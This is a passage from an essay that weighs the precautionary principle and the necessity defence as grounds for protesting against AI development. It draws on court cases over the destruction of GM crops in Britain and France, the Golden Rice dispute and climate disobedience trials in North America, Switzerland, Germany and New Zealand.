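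A threshold this high excludes opponents of vaccines, but also AI protesters, because AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. A lower threshold might require only that a substantial minority of the relevant experts take the threat seriously. AI protesters would pass, and opponents of vaccines would still fail. Opponents of nuclear power might also pass, at least if the threat they cite is a regional disaster. Opponents of an AI moratorium might pass too, since Bostrom and others have described several ways a halt could end badly.

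The lower threshold is still worth having because it rules out the most far-fetched cases. But experts can only establish that a danger is credible. They have no special authority over how much danger people should accept, which is what Aaronson and the protester disagreed about. Experts on AI are also harder to identify than experts on the climate. The people who know most about building these systems often work for the companies that sell them, and knowing how to build a system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

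### The missing upper limit

Like the rule of always minimising the chance of catastrophe, the bridging argument does not rule out more drastic tactics, including violence. If we replace "blockade" with "sabotage" in the fourth and sixth premises, the first three are unaffected, and under the fifth, citizens may still break the law when this would help.

One response is that violence would discredit the cause, and it probably would. The political theorist Karuna Mantena has argued that Gandhi and Martin Luther King rejected violence largely because they thought it futile. But a rule that forbids violence only because it would fail still allows any violence that would succeed. A group's pledge of nonviolence helps in practice, but the group has to justify it on grounds other than precaution.

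Another response is that protest must be proportionate, with its harms outweighed by the harm it prevents. For a finite catastrophe, this sets a limit. With the figures in the four-state example and a one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, a protest can do about 10 units of harm, as much as ten blockades, before its harm exceeds the expected harm it prevents. If the catastrophe is a thousand times worse, the limit rises to 10,000 units. If the catastrophe is infinitely bad, which is the case AI protesters describe, proportionality sets no limit.

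Rawls thought that civil disobedience should be nonviolent because it addresses the majority and expresses fidelity to the law. He said explicitly that this did not come from "abhorrence of the use of force in principle", and he allowed that forceful resistance might later be considered if the appeal to the majority failed. His main reason for nonviolence therefore does not apply to a protester who has given up on persuading the majority.

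Philosophers who write about climate protest have mostly based its limits on something other than the size of the danger. *Not just war* (2026) argues that the dominant form of just war theory cannot justify violent climate protest. *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* concludes that most uncivil climate resistance is unjustified, despite the great injustice of climate change. Hettinger, in *Environmental Disobedience*, finds it very hard to justify going beyond civil disobedience in a democracy, except perhaps because democracies represent only humans. That exception does not help AI protesters whose main concern is for humans.

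*Environmental activism and the fairness of costs argument for uncivil disobedience* holds that the costs of protest should fall on the people responsible for the threat, and that uncivil acts can sometimes target them more accurately than civil ones. This is a good reason to block an AI company's door instead of a public road. But the argument does not establish how large those costs may be.

The argument from consent does set a limit, because it rests on a right that the company's employees have too. Protesters who object to companies risking other people's lives cannot consistently risk the life of a security guard. The residents of Chandler had a fair complaint against Google, but some people there threw rocks and waved guns at the cars. That put others in danger without their consent, which was what the residents were complaining about.

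## Precaution and the destruction of genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops have already tried something close to the bridging argument in court. From the late 1990s, activists in Britain and France pulled up GM crops. When prosecutors charged them, they argued that they were averting a danger their governments had ignored.

Campaigners against GM crops at first demanded precaution from officials. In 1990 the European Community required anyone releasing GM organisms to get permission first, and campaigners pressed governments to refuse it, with considerable success. From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 enough governments refused to approve new ones to create an unofficial moratorium that lasted until 2004. But the moratorium did not cover field trials, which activists often targeted.

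The French lawyer Marie-Christine Etelin was among the first to use precaution as a defence for breaking the law. In January 1998, farmers destroyed GM maize seed at a factory in Nérac owned by the Swiss company Novartis. In *Fauchages d'OGM* (2017), published by Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of GM crops, Etelin recalls that four of the farmers wanted her to argue that they should go to prison, because they thought nothing else would rouse the public. She instead used the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, which addresses states, and extended it to citizens. The court still convicted the farmers.

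### The Norfolk maize trial

On 26 July 1999, Lord Melchett, the executive director of Greenpeace in Britain, led 27 other activists into a field of experimental GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk. Greenpeace (2000) described how they cut down part of the crop and sealed it in bags. Prosecutors charged all 28 with theft and criminal damage.

The jury acquitted the activists of theft in April 2000 but could not agree about criminal damage, according to Farmers Weekly's *Jury undecided in Melchett trial* (2000). At a retrial in September, a second jury deliberated for five hours and acquitted them of criminal damage. The Independent reported that the jurors had accepted a defence of "lawful excuse". Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, people may damage property to protect other property if they believe that the other property is in immediate need of protection and that their method is reasonable.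 The activists said they had acted to keep GM pollen from contaminating organic crops.

This defence is much easier for protesters to meet than the precautionary principle. The Act requires the belief to be honest but not well founded, so there is no plausibility threshold. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that a phone mast was about to ruin the neighbours' crops could rely on the same defence. Juries also give no reasons, so nobody knows whether these jurors thought GM maize was dangerous or only thought that Melchett believed it was.

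The acquittal had little legal effect beyond the case. In Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal ‘sets no precedent’* (2000), the agricultural lawyer William Neville said another jury could decide differently on similar facts. The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse".

*Greenpeace Trial* (2000), an article in the radical environmental newsletter Earth First! Action Update, noted that the activists' aim of removing the entire crop was also crucial to their defence. If they had trampled only a few rows for publicity, they could hardly have claimed to be protecting the neighbours from pollen. A blockade meant to win publicity has the same weakness, because it does not itself remove the danger.

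### The volunteer reapers and the French courts

French law is less favourable to this kind of protester. Its necessity defence, in Article 122-7 of the Penal Code, covers someone who faces a present or imminent danger and takes necessary action, proportionate to the threat, to protect a person or property. A sincere belief that the danger exists is not enough.

In June 1999 the farmer José Bové and others broke into a research greenhouse and destroyed several thousand GM rice plants. They pleaded necessity, citing risks to health and the environment and the need to alert the public. In 2002 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld their convictions. It accepted the appeal court's finding that there was no danger in the legal sense, because the plants were in a sealed greenhouse and the permit for a planned outdoor trial ruled out selling the rice in the near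 future. The appeal court had also said that the defendants had "many means of expression in a democratic society". They responded, without success, that official secrecy about the trials had made public debate impossible.

Activists founded the *faucheurs volontaires* (volunteer reapers) in 2003 to destroy GM crops openly. Hundreds of people who had not been charged asked to stand trial alongside those who had. In their best-known victory, a court in Orléans on 9 December 2005 acquitted 49 reapers who had destroyed maize trials run by the American company Monsanto. Noisette (2005) reported in *ORLEANS* that this was the first time a court had accepted a necessity defence in a GM case.

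The Orléans judges found that growing the maize outdoors led to an "uncontrolled spread of modified genes" through pollen and soil microbes, as quoted in Inf'OGM's *De légitimes, les fauchages deviennent légaux* (2006). They did not find that the maize was harmful to eat. The recommended distances between fields did not prevent the spread, and the instability of the modified plants made it extremely difficult to assess the risks over several generations. So the court treated the spread itself as the present danger, whatever the genes might later do. Because the spread was certain, this reasoning avoided the main difficulty with precaution, which is that the harm is uncertain.

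Etelin (2005), one of the defence lawyers, writes in *OGM* that the court then faulted the government for not putting the European rules on field trials into French law, which left the permits without basic safeguards and the defendants with no other way to get protection. The court held that they did not have to wait for the harm to happen. It also found their response proportionate, because they had acted without violence and destroyed only the modified plants. It still ordered them to pay Monsanto about €6,000 of the €389,521 the company had asked for.

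On 27 June 2006 the Orléans appeal court overturned the acquittals and convicted all 49 defendants. It gave 48 of them two-month suspended sentences and sentenced the other, Jean-Émile Sanchez, to two months in prison. According to Inf'OGM, the prosecutor had argued that scientists still disagreed about GM crops and that there was no evidence of a present danger. Appeal courts also reversed later acquittals at Versailles and Chartres.

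The Court of Cassation gave its clearest ruling on the necessity defence in 2011, in the Chartres case. Verriere (2011), in *Prison avec sursis et amendes confirmées pour les 57 faucheurs de Poinville*, reported the court's view that GM plants presented a risk but not a danger, and that a risk alone could not justify destroying them. This almost rules out a defence based on precaution, because people invoke precaution when they cannot yet show that something is dangerous, and necessity requires them to show that it is. Defendants who rely more heavily on scientific uncertainty therefore concede more clearly that they cannot meet the test.

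### Who may apply Article 5

The reapers' lawyers had hoped that a constitutional change, France's Charter for the Environment, would help. The Charter came into force on 1 March 2005. Its Article 5 applies where damage is scientifically uncertain but could affect the environment seriously and irreversibly. Public authorities must then assess the risks and adopt provisional and proportionate measures, each within its own area of responsibility. The parliamentary report *L'évaluation de la mise en œuvre de l'article 5 de la Charte* (Gest and Tourtelier, 2010) describes the precautionary principle as a framework for public authorities managing an uncertain risk.

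Courts read the precautionary principle the same way. According to Etelin's summary of fifteen years of trials, judges held that the state's failure to apply the principle could not justify citizens in applying it directly. That holding contradicts the fifth premise of the bridging argument.

In 2007, the Versailles appeal court added a democratic reason for rejecting the defence. *Des militants anti-glyphosate épargnés en première instance* (2021), a legal commentary, quotes the court's warning that accepting it would justify every offence committed to draw attention to "a disagreement with decisions democratically taken". The warning is overstated, because defendants would still have to prove danger and proportionality. But the court was right to worry, since people with much weaker grounds for fear could make the same plea.

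Some of the Versailles defendants went to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their case inadmissible in 2010. Noisette (2010) reported in *FRANCE* that the judges did not accept that the defendants were victims. The defendants did not live near the fields, had chosen them partly for ease of access, and said they had acted mainly for the collective interest. An AI protester could also claim a personal interest, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the protester too.

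One French acquittal became final because the prosecution did not appeal. In 2016 about 150 people destroyed three hectares of herbicide-tolerant sunflowers at Elne, near the Spanish border, and prosecutors charged one of them. A court in Perpignan accepted his plea of necessity in December 2020. According to *OGM : relaxe pour les Faucheurs au nom de l’état de nécessité* (Noisette, 2021), the judges held that the danger was "real and present" because it was in the field itself. They cited lasting and perhaps irreversible environmental effects of the herbicides used on the crop, and a breach of the precautionary principle.

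The judges had also concluded that the sunflowers were unauthorised GM plants. They said that this alone did not excuse destroying the plants, but it must have helped them see the grower as the one who had failed to take precautions. The Court of Cassation had rejected the necessity defence in a similar sunflower case in 2016, so the Perpignan judgment looks like an exception. The closest AI equivalent to the Perpignan case would be a blockade of a company that had released a dangerous system without a legally required permit.

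The legal commentary criticises a related acquittal from 2021, when a court in Foix cleared activists who had painted over containers of the weedkiller Roundup in shops. The court held that they had needed to inform the public. In at least one shop, staff had put most of the containers back on the shelves by the time police arrived. The commentary points out that the paint removed no danger, whereas pulling up a GM crop at least destroyed the plants that the activists feared. It suggests freedom of expression as a better defence for a protest that informs people, but doubts that this would excuse damaging property.

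### GM crops in hindsight

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies report that drew on nearly 900 publications, found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It compared long-term health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no pattern that pointed to harm. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though it said long-term environmental changes were hard to assess.

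The review was less favorable to the industry on other points. Weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used with some GM crops, which was a major problem for farmers, and national yields had not risen noticeably faster since GM crops arrived. The committee also confirmed that modified genes had spread to other plants, so the Orléans judges were right about the spread. But it knew of no case in which genes moving from a GM crop to a wild relative had harmed the environment. The clearest damage was to farmers who could no longer sell their harvest as free of GM material.

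These findings count against treating the danger as established, and against Taleb's use of the ruin argument, which he and his co-authors applied to GM crops in particular. They don't prove that precaution was wrong in 1999, when there was much less evidence, just as a safe journey doesn't prove that wearing a seat belt was a mistake.

Precaution also seems a poor reason to destroy an experiment. Article 5 calls for risk assessment, and field trials are one of the main ways to assess risk. The reapers could answer that an outdoor trial spreads the genes it is meant to test, so the assessment should happen indoors. This is a fair argument against the Orléans maize trials, but it doesn't apply to the plants Bové's group had destroyed in a sealed greenhouse.

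European law has slowly become more permissive about newer methods. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by recent gene-editing techniques fell under the GM rules, even if they contained no genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Plants with more complex changes and those edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the old rules. The exemption applies only two years after the new law enters into force, so the old rules still governed edited plants in 2026. A precautionary measure can therefore last for decades even if it is provisional, as Article 5 requires.

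### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids every option is most serious where precaution has caused deaths. Critics of the GM protests usually give Golden Rice as the example. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries.

On 8 August 2013, protesters in the Philippines broke into a Golden Rice trial in the province of Camarines Sur and tore up the plants. Newspapers around the world covered the destruction, but it probably delayed the rice very little because the researchers had other plots.

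Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) tried to measure the harm of a much longer delay in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade by not introducing the rice, counting years lived with illness or blindness as well as years lost to early death. They relied on earlier estimates of how much disease vitamin A deficiency causes in India and how much of it the rice could prevent. One of those estimates, by Alexander Stein and colleagues, put the total burden at 2.3 million life-years a year, so Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is about 6 per cent of the burden over the decade.

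In their main calculation, Wesseler and Zilberman used the delay in approval to estimate how large the crop's costs must have seemed. Approving a crop may bring costs that a government cannot undo, so it can be rational to wait for more information even when the expected benefits are larger than the expected costs. They modeled the value of waiting and found that delay was worthwhile only if the costs seemed to be at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power.

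That last step is doubtful. A government might delay because of slow officials or unfinished research, and under the model that delay would still count as the effect of opposition. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that activists were not the main obstacle, because breeders had not yet produced a variety that farmers would want to grow. The version announced in 2000 contained too little beta-carotene, and researchers published a much richer one only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that its leading candidate yielded less than comparable local varieties. If no good variety existed before 2012, most of the lost life-years in the estimate cannot be blamed on precaution.

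The harm of a delay also depends on the alternatives. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to about 15 per cent in 2008, without Golden Rice. Opponents could reasonably say that supplements and a better diet were safer ways to reduce the deficiency. But supplements do not reach every child, and a government can provide Golden Rice as well.

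In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. A group of farmers, scientists and campaigners, including Greenpeace, challenged the approval in court. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and stopped further planting until government agencies proved that the rice was safe and that they had followed the law. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found no safety concerns. In August, the court refused to reconsider, so farmers could not grow the rice unless the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

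The Philippine judges could rely on precaution because the country's rules for environmental cases require courts to apply the principle when a causal link is scientifically uncertain. The French reapers had asked courts to excuse private citizens for acting on the principle, but the Philippine petitioners asked a court to apply it to the government. Their lawsuit stopped planting nationwide, whereas the crop destruction in 2013 had barely slowed one trial.

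Banning Golden Rice is a precaution that could lead to many deaths while protecting people from a harm that scientists have not found. Under Steel's consistency rule, a version of the precautionary principle that forbade the rice because it might harm children's health would probably forbid the ban for the same reason. This example does not prove that all precaution is self-defeating.

### What AI campaigners have learned from GM protests

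In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests studied the European campaign against GM crops to find out whether protesters could bring about a pause in AI development. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours reading and surveyed six historians.

It found that opposition to GM food rose very quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The protests were often small, but they attracted a lot of press coverage, and the protesters had allies in government, especially in Green parties. Campaigners also persuaded supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, which signaled to politicians that consumers didn't want them.

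The researcher advised AI protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf. The researcher also suggested seeking allies among artists whose work AI companies use, and possibly disrupting prominent AI events, but advised against sabotaging computer chip production. The researcher was unsure about blockades. Activists had blocked ships carrying GM crops without much public backlash, and the public might react similarly to protesters blocking the door of an AI company. However, many AI safety researchers work for the companies that protesters would be blocking, whereas GM protesters had no allies inside Monsanto.

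The study treats crop destruction as a tactic that worked directly. Activists often destroyed crops secretly to make trials more expensive, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that fall must have had other causes, since companies had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell during the moratorium.

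The researcher also thought that the AI industry was lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies once had, but that comparison is now out of date. A more lasting finding is that the public turned against GM crops because of events that had no logical connection with the crops. An outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people uneasy about food and genetics in general. When a reader objected that Europe had been wrong to regulate the crops so heavily, the researcher agreed and said that fears about AI seemed more credible. The GM campaign is therefore good evidence that a small movement can win a moratorium, but it gives no reason to think that such a movement is right.

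### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

With both GM crops and AI, powerful companies introduced a profitable technology before anyone could rule out serious long-term harm, and protesters acted on a forecast instead of waiting for a disaster. Governments had permitted the work, so the protesters were also challenging a public decision. A French court following the 2011 ruling would probably call the threat from AI, like that from GM crops, a risk and not a danger.

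Scientific reviews have repeatedly found approved GM foods as safe as other foods, while many AI researchers share the fears about AI. A plausibility threshold could therefore exclude most fears about GM food and still admit those about AI.

Crop destruction also acted on the feared hazard much more directly than a blockade does. Pulling up a field of maize before it flowered stopped that field's pollen even if every other field remained, so in the terms of the four-state example, the act was decisive on a small scale. Blocking an office lobby leaves an AI model untouched. A national ban on a crop also protects that country's fields even if other countries grow it, whereas a national halt to AI does not protect a country from AI developed elsewhere.

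The case for precaution is stronger for AI than for GM crops because nobody could correct an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. A government can withdraw a GM seed from sale, and although genes that have spread may persist, farmers and regulators can limit the damage once they notice it. A halt is easier to reverse than either kind of harm, since a government can later approve the crop or let AI development resume, although it cannot restore the sight or lives people lost in the meantime.

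The risks of GM crops and AI are also distributed differently. The Norfolk activists were worried about organic farmers, who gained nothing from their neighbour's maize, and the farmer who grew it lost the crop. European shoppers gave up very little by refusing GM food because they already had plenty to eat. The heaviest losses from delaying Golden Rice would fall on poor children in Asia, whom the protesters had not consulted. With AI, everyone shares the risk of extinction, including the protesters and engineers, so nobody can accuse the protesters of guarding only their own interests, even if a long delay would harm the sick more than the healthy.

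## Precaution and necessity in climate disobedience

French courts rejected the GM activists' necessity plea largely because they saw the crops as a risk rather than a danger. Climate protesters have much stronger evidence, since scientists can measure the warming and estimate how many people it will kill. Most courts have still been no more receptive to their plea, which suggests that weak evidence was not the only obstacle. Several of the courts' reasons would also apply to AI protesters, however strong the evidence of danger became.

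### How climate groups use precaution

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 and became famous for blocking roads and bridges. Extinction Rebellion UK demands that the whole of society "move into a new precautionary paradigm", in which life is sacred, and refers to the "extreme cascading risks humanity now faces". This wording contains no standard of evidence or decision rule. It also does not imply a particular timetable, since one version of the demand sets 2025 as the deadline for net-zero emissions, while the version in *Our Demands* has the same precautionary wording and no date.

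The movement defends breaking the law on other grounds. Extinction Rebellion UK argues that voting, petitions and letters to members of parliament have failed because powerful interests prevent change. Scientists for Extinction Rebellion declare that scientists have tried every conventional method and that continued government inaction justifies peaceful lawbreaking. These claims correspond to the second and third premises of the bridging argument, that the government has failed and that lawful protest is inadequate.

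One argument for cutting emissions is that they already do harm and that further emissions will do more. Extinction Rebellion's *XR Fundamentals Tell the Truth* (2020) says the crisis "has arrived", and Extinction Rebellion NYC's *The Emergency* cites 1.1°C of warming so far. This argument doesn't require the precautionary principle. A government could accept it just by weighing costs against benefits, as governments did when they took lead out of petrol.

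The other argument concerns extreme outcomes that may never happen. At a tipping point, part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. A series of such changes might conceivably end in the collapse of civilisation. The worst of these outcomes are deeply uncertain, so this argument does need precautionary reasoning, along with something like Hopster's plausibility threshold to exclude far-fetched scenarios.

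Extinction Rebellion argues from both precaution and established harm, but it relies mostly on established harm. Its demand to cut emissions would be justified even if tipping points were unknown, although its 2025 deadline would be harder to defend. Just Stop Oil's supporters often put the matter more plainly. After a jury acquitted six of them, one defendant said, without mentioning precaution, that they opposed fossil fuels and wanted the government to decarbonise the economy rapidly (Salisbury CND, *Six Just Stop Oil supporters acquitted*).

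### Brownlee on last resort, indirect action and conviction

Howard Breen and Melanie Murray joined highway blockades and other protests in British Columbia in 2021 and 2022. For their trial, R v Breen, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee wrote *Expert Report* (2023), which sets three conditions for such protests to be justified. The protest must respond to a substantial injustice or another morally urgent situation, be a last resort, and be parsimonious, meaning no more severe than necessary.

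Brownlee distinguishes absolute from relative futility in judging whether disobedience is a last resort. Standing on your head is an absolutely futile way to cure cancer. Throwing one bucket of water after another on a burning house is only relatively futile, because it might eventually put out the fire, but too late to save the house. Brownlee thinks disobedience is a last resort even if the alternatives are only relatively futile. Other people's failed efforts count as well, so someone protesting for the first time does not have to spend years writing letters beforehand.

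This is a better test than absolute futility, which nobody in a democracy could meet. But applying it requires some idea of how fast the danger is growing. Climate scientists can compare the rate of warming with the effect of existing policies. AI protesters have no such measurements, so their answer will depend on when they expect the catastrophe.

Breen and Murray's blockades were mostly indirect disobedience, since the two broke laws they did not oppose. Brownlee defends indirect disobedience on the grounds that direct disobedience is often impossible or wrong. Opponents of police brutality cannot disobey it, and it would be wrong for someone who objected to executing rapists to protest by committing rape. This is a good argument for choosing indirect over direct disobedience, but it doesn't establish that indirect disobedience will achieve anything.

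The parsimony condition does not require success either. It compares the severity of the protest with what would be needed to avert the threat, and with the threat itself. For a global catastrophe, both comparisons allow a great deal of disruption. Brownlee's more practical advice, to keep blockades away from emergency routes and let ambulances through, limits protesters more.

Brownlee also proposes an excuse for people who act from deep conviction. Unlike a justification, which shows that an act was right, an excuse means that the person deserves less blame or none, even if the act was wrong. The legal scholar Jeremy Horder had defended such an excuse for private matters, such as refusing a blood transfusion, but denied that it covered civil disobedience. Brownlee argues that civil disobedients have a stronger claim to it because they act openly and risk punishment.

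AI protesters could rely on this excuse without proving that AI is dangerous, but sincere opponents of vaccines could rely on it too. Brownlee rejects a version based on compulsion because it would best protect people such as parents who treat a child's diabetes with prayer alone. Brownlee instead tries to exclude blind zeal by basing the excuse on people's capacity to reflect and give reasons, but people can reflect carefully and still be badly wrong about the facts.

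The court accepted as evidence only parts of the report's early pages, which cover the history, definition and democratic function of civil disobedience. The detailed arguments about relative futility and conviction come later.

### Necessity as a decision rule

Breen and Murray relied on the necessity defence, which excuses or justifies a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The usual examples are simple emergencies. A prisoner may escape from a burning jail, and someone lost in the woods may break into a cabin for food. Boochever (1991), in *United States v. Schoon*, lists four things that defendants in American federal courts have to show:

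1. They faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their act to avert the harm directly.
4. They had no legal alternative.

The necessity defence differs from expected-value weighing because an act has to pass each of its four tests separately, although Boochever calls the defence essentially utilitarian. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous and an independent one-in-10,000 chance that a blockade would be decisive. With the values in the four-state example, the blockade has the higher expected value by about 9 units. It easily passes the first test if the court accepts the danger, since one day's disruption is a much lesser evil than a catastrophe. But it fails the third test, however large the catastrophe, because a one-in-10,000 chance is far smaller than the prisoner's chance of escaping the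 fire by leaving the cell.

The imminence test conflicts most sharply with precaution, because precaution means acting early, while someone who relies on necessity usually has to wait until the harm is close. Necessity also differs from precaution in requiring people to use legal alternatives, since the governments that bear most precautionary duties can carry them out lawfully.

Canadian courts also ask whether the defendant had any real choice. In May 2024 Judge Ronald Lamperson convicted Breen and Murray, although he had no doubt that climate change was an existential threat to life. According to The Tyee's *Climate Change Activists Convicted Civil Disobedience* (2024), he found that the peril was not sufficiently imminent and unavoidable, and that the protests were "choices" rather than morally involuntary acts. Anyone who followed a decision rule would then have trouble using the defence,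 since comparing a march with a blockade and picking the blockade is a choice. Brownlee had criticised the involuntariness rationale for treating principled lawbreaking as a kind of human weakness, which poorly describes someone like Rosa Parks.

Precaution and necessity also place the burden of proof differently. Strong precaution often puts it on the developer, but a necessity defence never requires an oil company to show that its product is safe. In Washington State, protesters must prove on the balance of probabilities that their act was necessary. In New Zealand, once there is some evidence for the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, as Robinson (2024) explains in *New Zealand Police v Brorens*. The New Zealand rule seems closer to precaution because it resolves doubt in the protesters' favour. But the doubt must be about whether the protest was necessary,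 not just about whether coal or AI is safe.

### Schoon and indirect protest

In December 1989, about thirty people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and obstructed its work. They wanted the United States to end its involvement in El Salvador. The trial judge refused to let three of them argue necessity. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed and ruled that the defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience.

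Boochever gave three reasons. First, the existence of a lawful policy is not a harm a court can recognise, and its general effects are too diffuse to count as one. Second, obstructing a tax office could not save anyone in El Salvador unless Congress changed its policy. Third, because Congress can always change its policy, lobbying it is always a legal alternative, however unlikely to work. He deliberately did not rely on imminence, since indirect protests can concern imminent harms.

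The first reason is the least convincing, because deaths caused by a policy are just as harmful when the policy is lawful. The causation reason is much stronger, and it applies equally to a blockade of an AI office, which could prevent a catastrophe only through other people's reactions.

Boochever contrasted this with blocking the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city had ordered added to its drinking water. That would be direct disobedience, and the necessity defence might be available. The substance is only suspected of causing cancer, so he can't have thought that every uncertainty about harm ruled out the defence. It might apply because the protesters would keep the substance out of the water. The Orléans judges reasoned similarly about the spread of modified genes.

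Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but thought earlier decisions prevented the court from ruling out the defence in every such case. The ruling binds only federal courts in that region. People who block a private company's door usually face state charges, and state courts can define necessity differently.

### The valve-turner and the Spokane railway

In October 2016, Ken Ward cut a padlock at a pipeline facility in Washington State and closed a valve. Other activists closed valves in three more states, and together they briefly stopped the flow of Canadian tar sands oil into the United States. The trial judge excluded all evidence of necessity. One jury deadlocked, and a second convicted Ward of burglary.

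The state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in 2019. Mann (2019) held in *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* that a jury should have decided whether Ward's beliefs were reasonable. Ward had offered evidence of more than forty years of mostly unsuccessful environmental campaigning, and expert testimony that civil disobedience works. He did not have to prove that closing the valve had reduced the harm, only that he had intended it to.

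The state argued that the protest was merely symbolic. Mann accepted that it would have been symbolic if it had targeted global warming as a whole, since its effect would have been infinitesimal. But Ward also objected to tar sands oil in particular, as an especially potent cause of warming, and to the effects of rising seas on Washington. The court therefore treated the protest as a direct way of stopping one source of harm.

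This distinction depends too much on how the protest's target is described. The closed valve held back the same oil for the same time, whether Ward was protesting against tar sands or against climate change. Still, Ward physically stopped what he objected to, and the Tucson protesters did not. AI protesters might likewise describe their target as one company's next model, but that would not help them much if training continued during their lobby sit-in.

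In a second Washington case, the Reverend George Taylor stopped work in a Spokane train yard for 45 minutes to protest against coal and oil trains. A lower court ruled that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a constitutional law. The state's Supreme Court rejected that view in 2021. Owens (2021), in *State of Washington ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*, imagines a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. The hiker could in theory have lobbied earlier for an exemption from the trespass law, but that would not have been a reasonable alternative. If lawful methods have repeatedly failed, a jury may decide that they were not reasonable alternatives either.

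This is almost the opposite of Schoon, and close to Brownlee's idea of relative futility. It helped Taylor that he feared something more specific than climate change. An expert testified that trains carrying oil could derail in Spokane, and trains on similar routes had already derailed. Past accidents give people some basis for estimating a risk, but AI protesters have no such basis for estimating the risk of extinction.

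Both decisions gave the defendants a chance to persuade a jury that their climate protests were necessary, but neither established that they were. Ward never used that chance. In 2020 Ward pleaded guilty to trespass and received no further punishment, the Associated Press (2020) reported. Washington is also unusually favourable to the argument because, as Robinson notes, its necessity defence does not require imminent harm.

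In neighbouring Oregon, a jury did hear the necessity defence, in the trial of five activists who had built a vegetable garden on railway tracks leading to an oil company in Portland. They admitted building it, but the jury could not agree on a verdict, and the prosecutor dropped the case, according to Willamette Week's *Multnomah County Drops Charges Against Climate Activists Who Blocked Portland Railroad Tracks* (2020).

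### A fifth of a life in Dunedin

The most detailed use of climate science to test the necessity defence comes from New Zealand. On 4 December 2021, Extinction Rebellion activists stopped a train in Dunedin that was carrying coal to a dairy factory. Some lay on the track with their arms in metal pipes, and others climbed onto the wagons. Two of them, Abigail Liddy and Bruce Mahalski, testified that they had acted to save lives.

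The protesters relied on a 2021 article by R. Daniel Bressler, which estimated that every 4,434 metric tons of carbon dioxide emitted would cause one extra death by 2100. Their lawyer argued that stopping one coal train in five would save a life. Robinson, the judge, calculated that a train of twelve wagons, each carrying 40 tons of coal, would produce about 960 tons of carbon dioxide, so burning the coal from nearly five trains would cause one death. By that calculation, protesters would have to stop all five trains to save one person, and stopping only one would save nobody.

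The judge was right about the lawyer's mistake, but the conclusion about a single train is doubtful. If the estimate is sound, one trainload adds roughly a fifth of a death on average. Robinson later wrote of saving "one-fifth of a person", apparently to show that the claim was unreasonable. But a fifth of a death is a serious harm in terms of expected value, just as a fifth of the tickets in a lottery with one prize is worth something. Preventing that harm would be well worth a few hours' disruption.

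The better objection is that the protest did not keep the coal in the ground. The activists accepted that they would only delay the train, and Robinson thought the next shipment would make up any shortfall. Coal trains ran daily during the dairy season, and the activists had chosen the date because it was the anniversary of the first Extinction Rebellion protest. The judge concluded that the action was symbolic and therefore not necessary to save lives.

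Robinson rejected the defence on several other grounds. Nobody could say who would die, or whether that person had been born yet, and later cuts in emissions might prevent the death. The lawyer replied that the harm becomes inevitable when the coal burns, so courts should measure imminence from that moment. This is a sensible way to treat a slow but irreversible harm, and defenders of precaution would welcome it. The judge answered that only a higher court could make that change to the law.

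The dairy company also had official permission to burn the coal. Robinson held that protesters could not use necessity to attack a lawful decision when they could petition parliament, join a party or go to court, even if they thought these methods futile. The judge relied partly on an English ruling against people who had uprooted GM crops. It held, as French judges did in the volunteer reapers' cases, that private citizens should not step in where a public authority is responsible for protecting the public.

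Robinson accepted the science and found the activists' belief in an impending climate catastrophe "well founded and held in good faith". Most of the charges failed anyway, for the unrelated reason that prosecutors had left gaps in their evidence about the railway's permission and the driver's duties.

### Acquittals and reversals

Robinson knew of no comparable country where necessity had excused an environmental trespass, except where a jury had probably ignored the law. But at least one judge, in Massachusetts, had found 13 people not guilty on grounds of necessity after they blocked the construction of a gas pipeline in Boston, according to the Sightline Institute. Like Ward, they objected to the pipeline itself.

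Judges in Switzerland and Germany have also accepted the defence, but higher courts reversed their decisions. In January 2020 a Swiss judge acquitted twelve activists who had played tennis in a Lausanne branch of the bank Credit Suisse to protest against its fossil fuel investments. An appeal court convicted them that September, and the country's highest court agreed in 2021 that the danger was not imminent in the legal sense. In 2022 a judge in Flensburg, Germany, acquitted a man who had occupied a tree to stop developers from felling it for a hotel. A higher court overturned the acquittal the following year. Higher courts in France similarly reversed acquittals in the GM cases.

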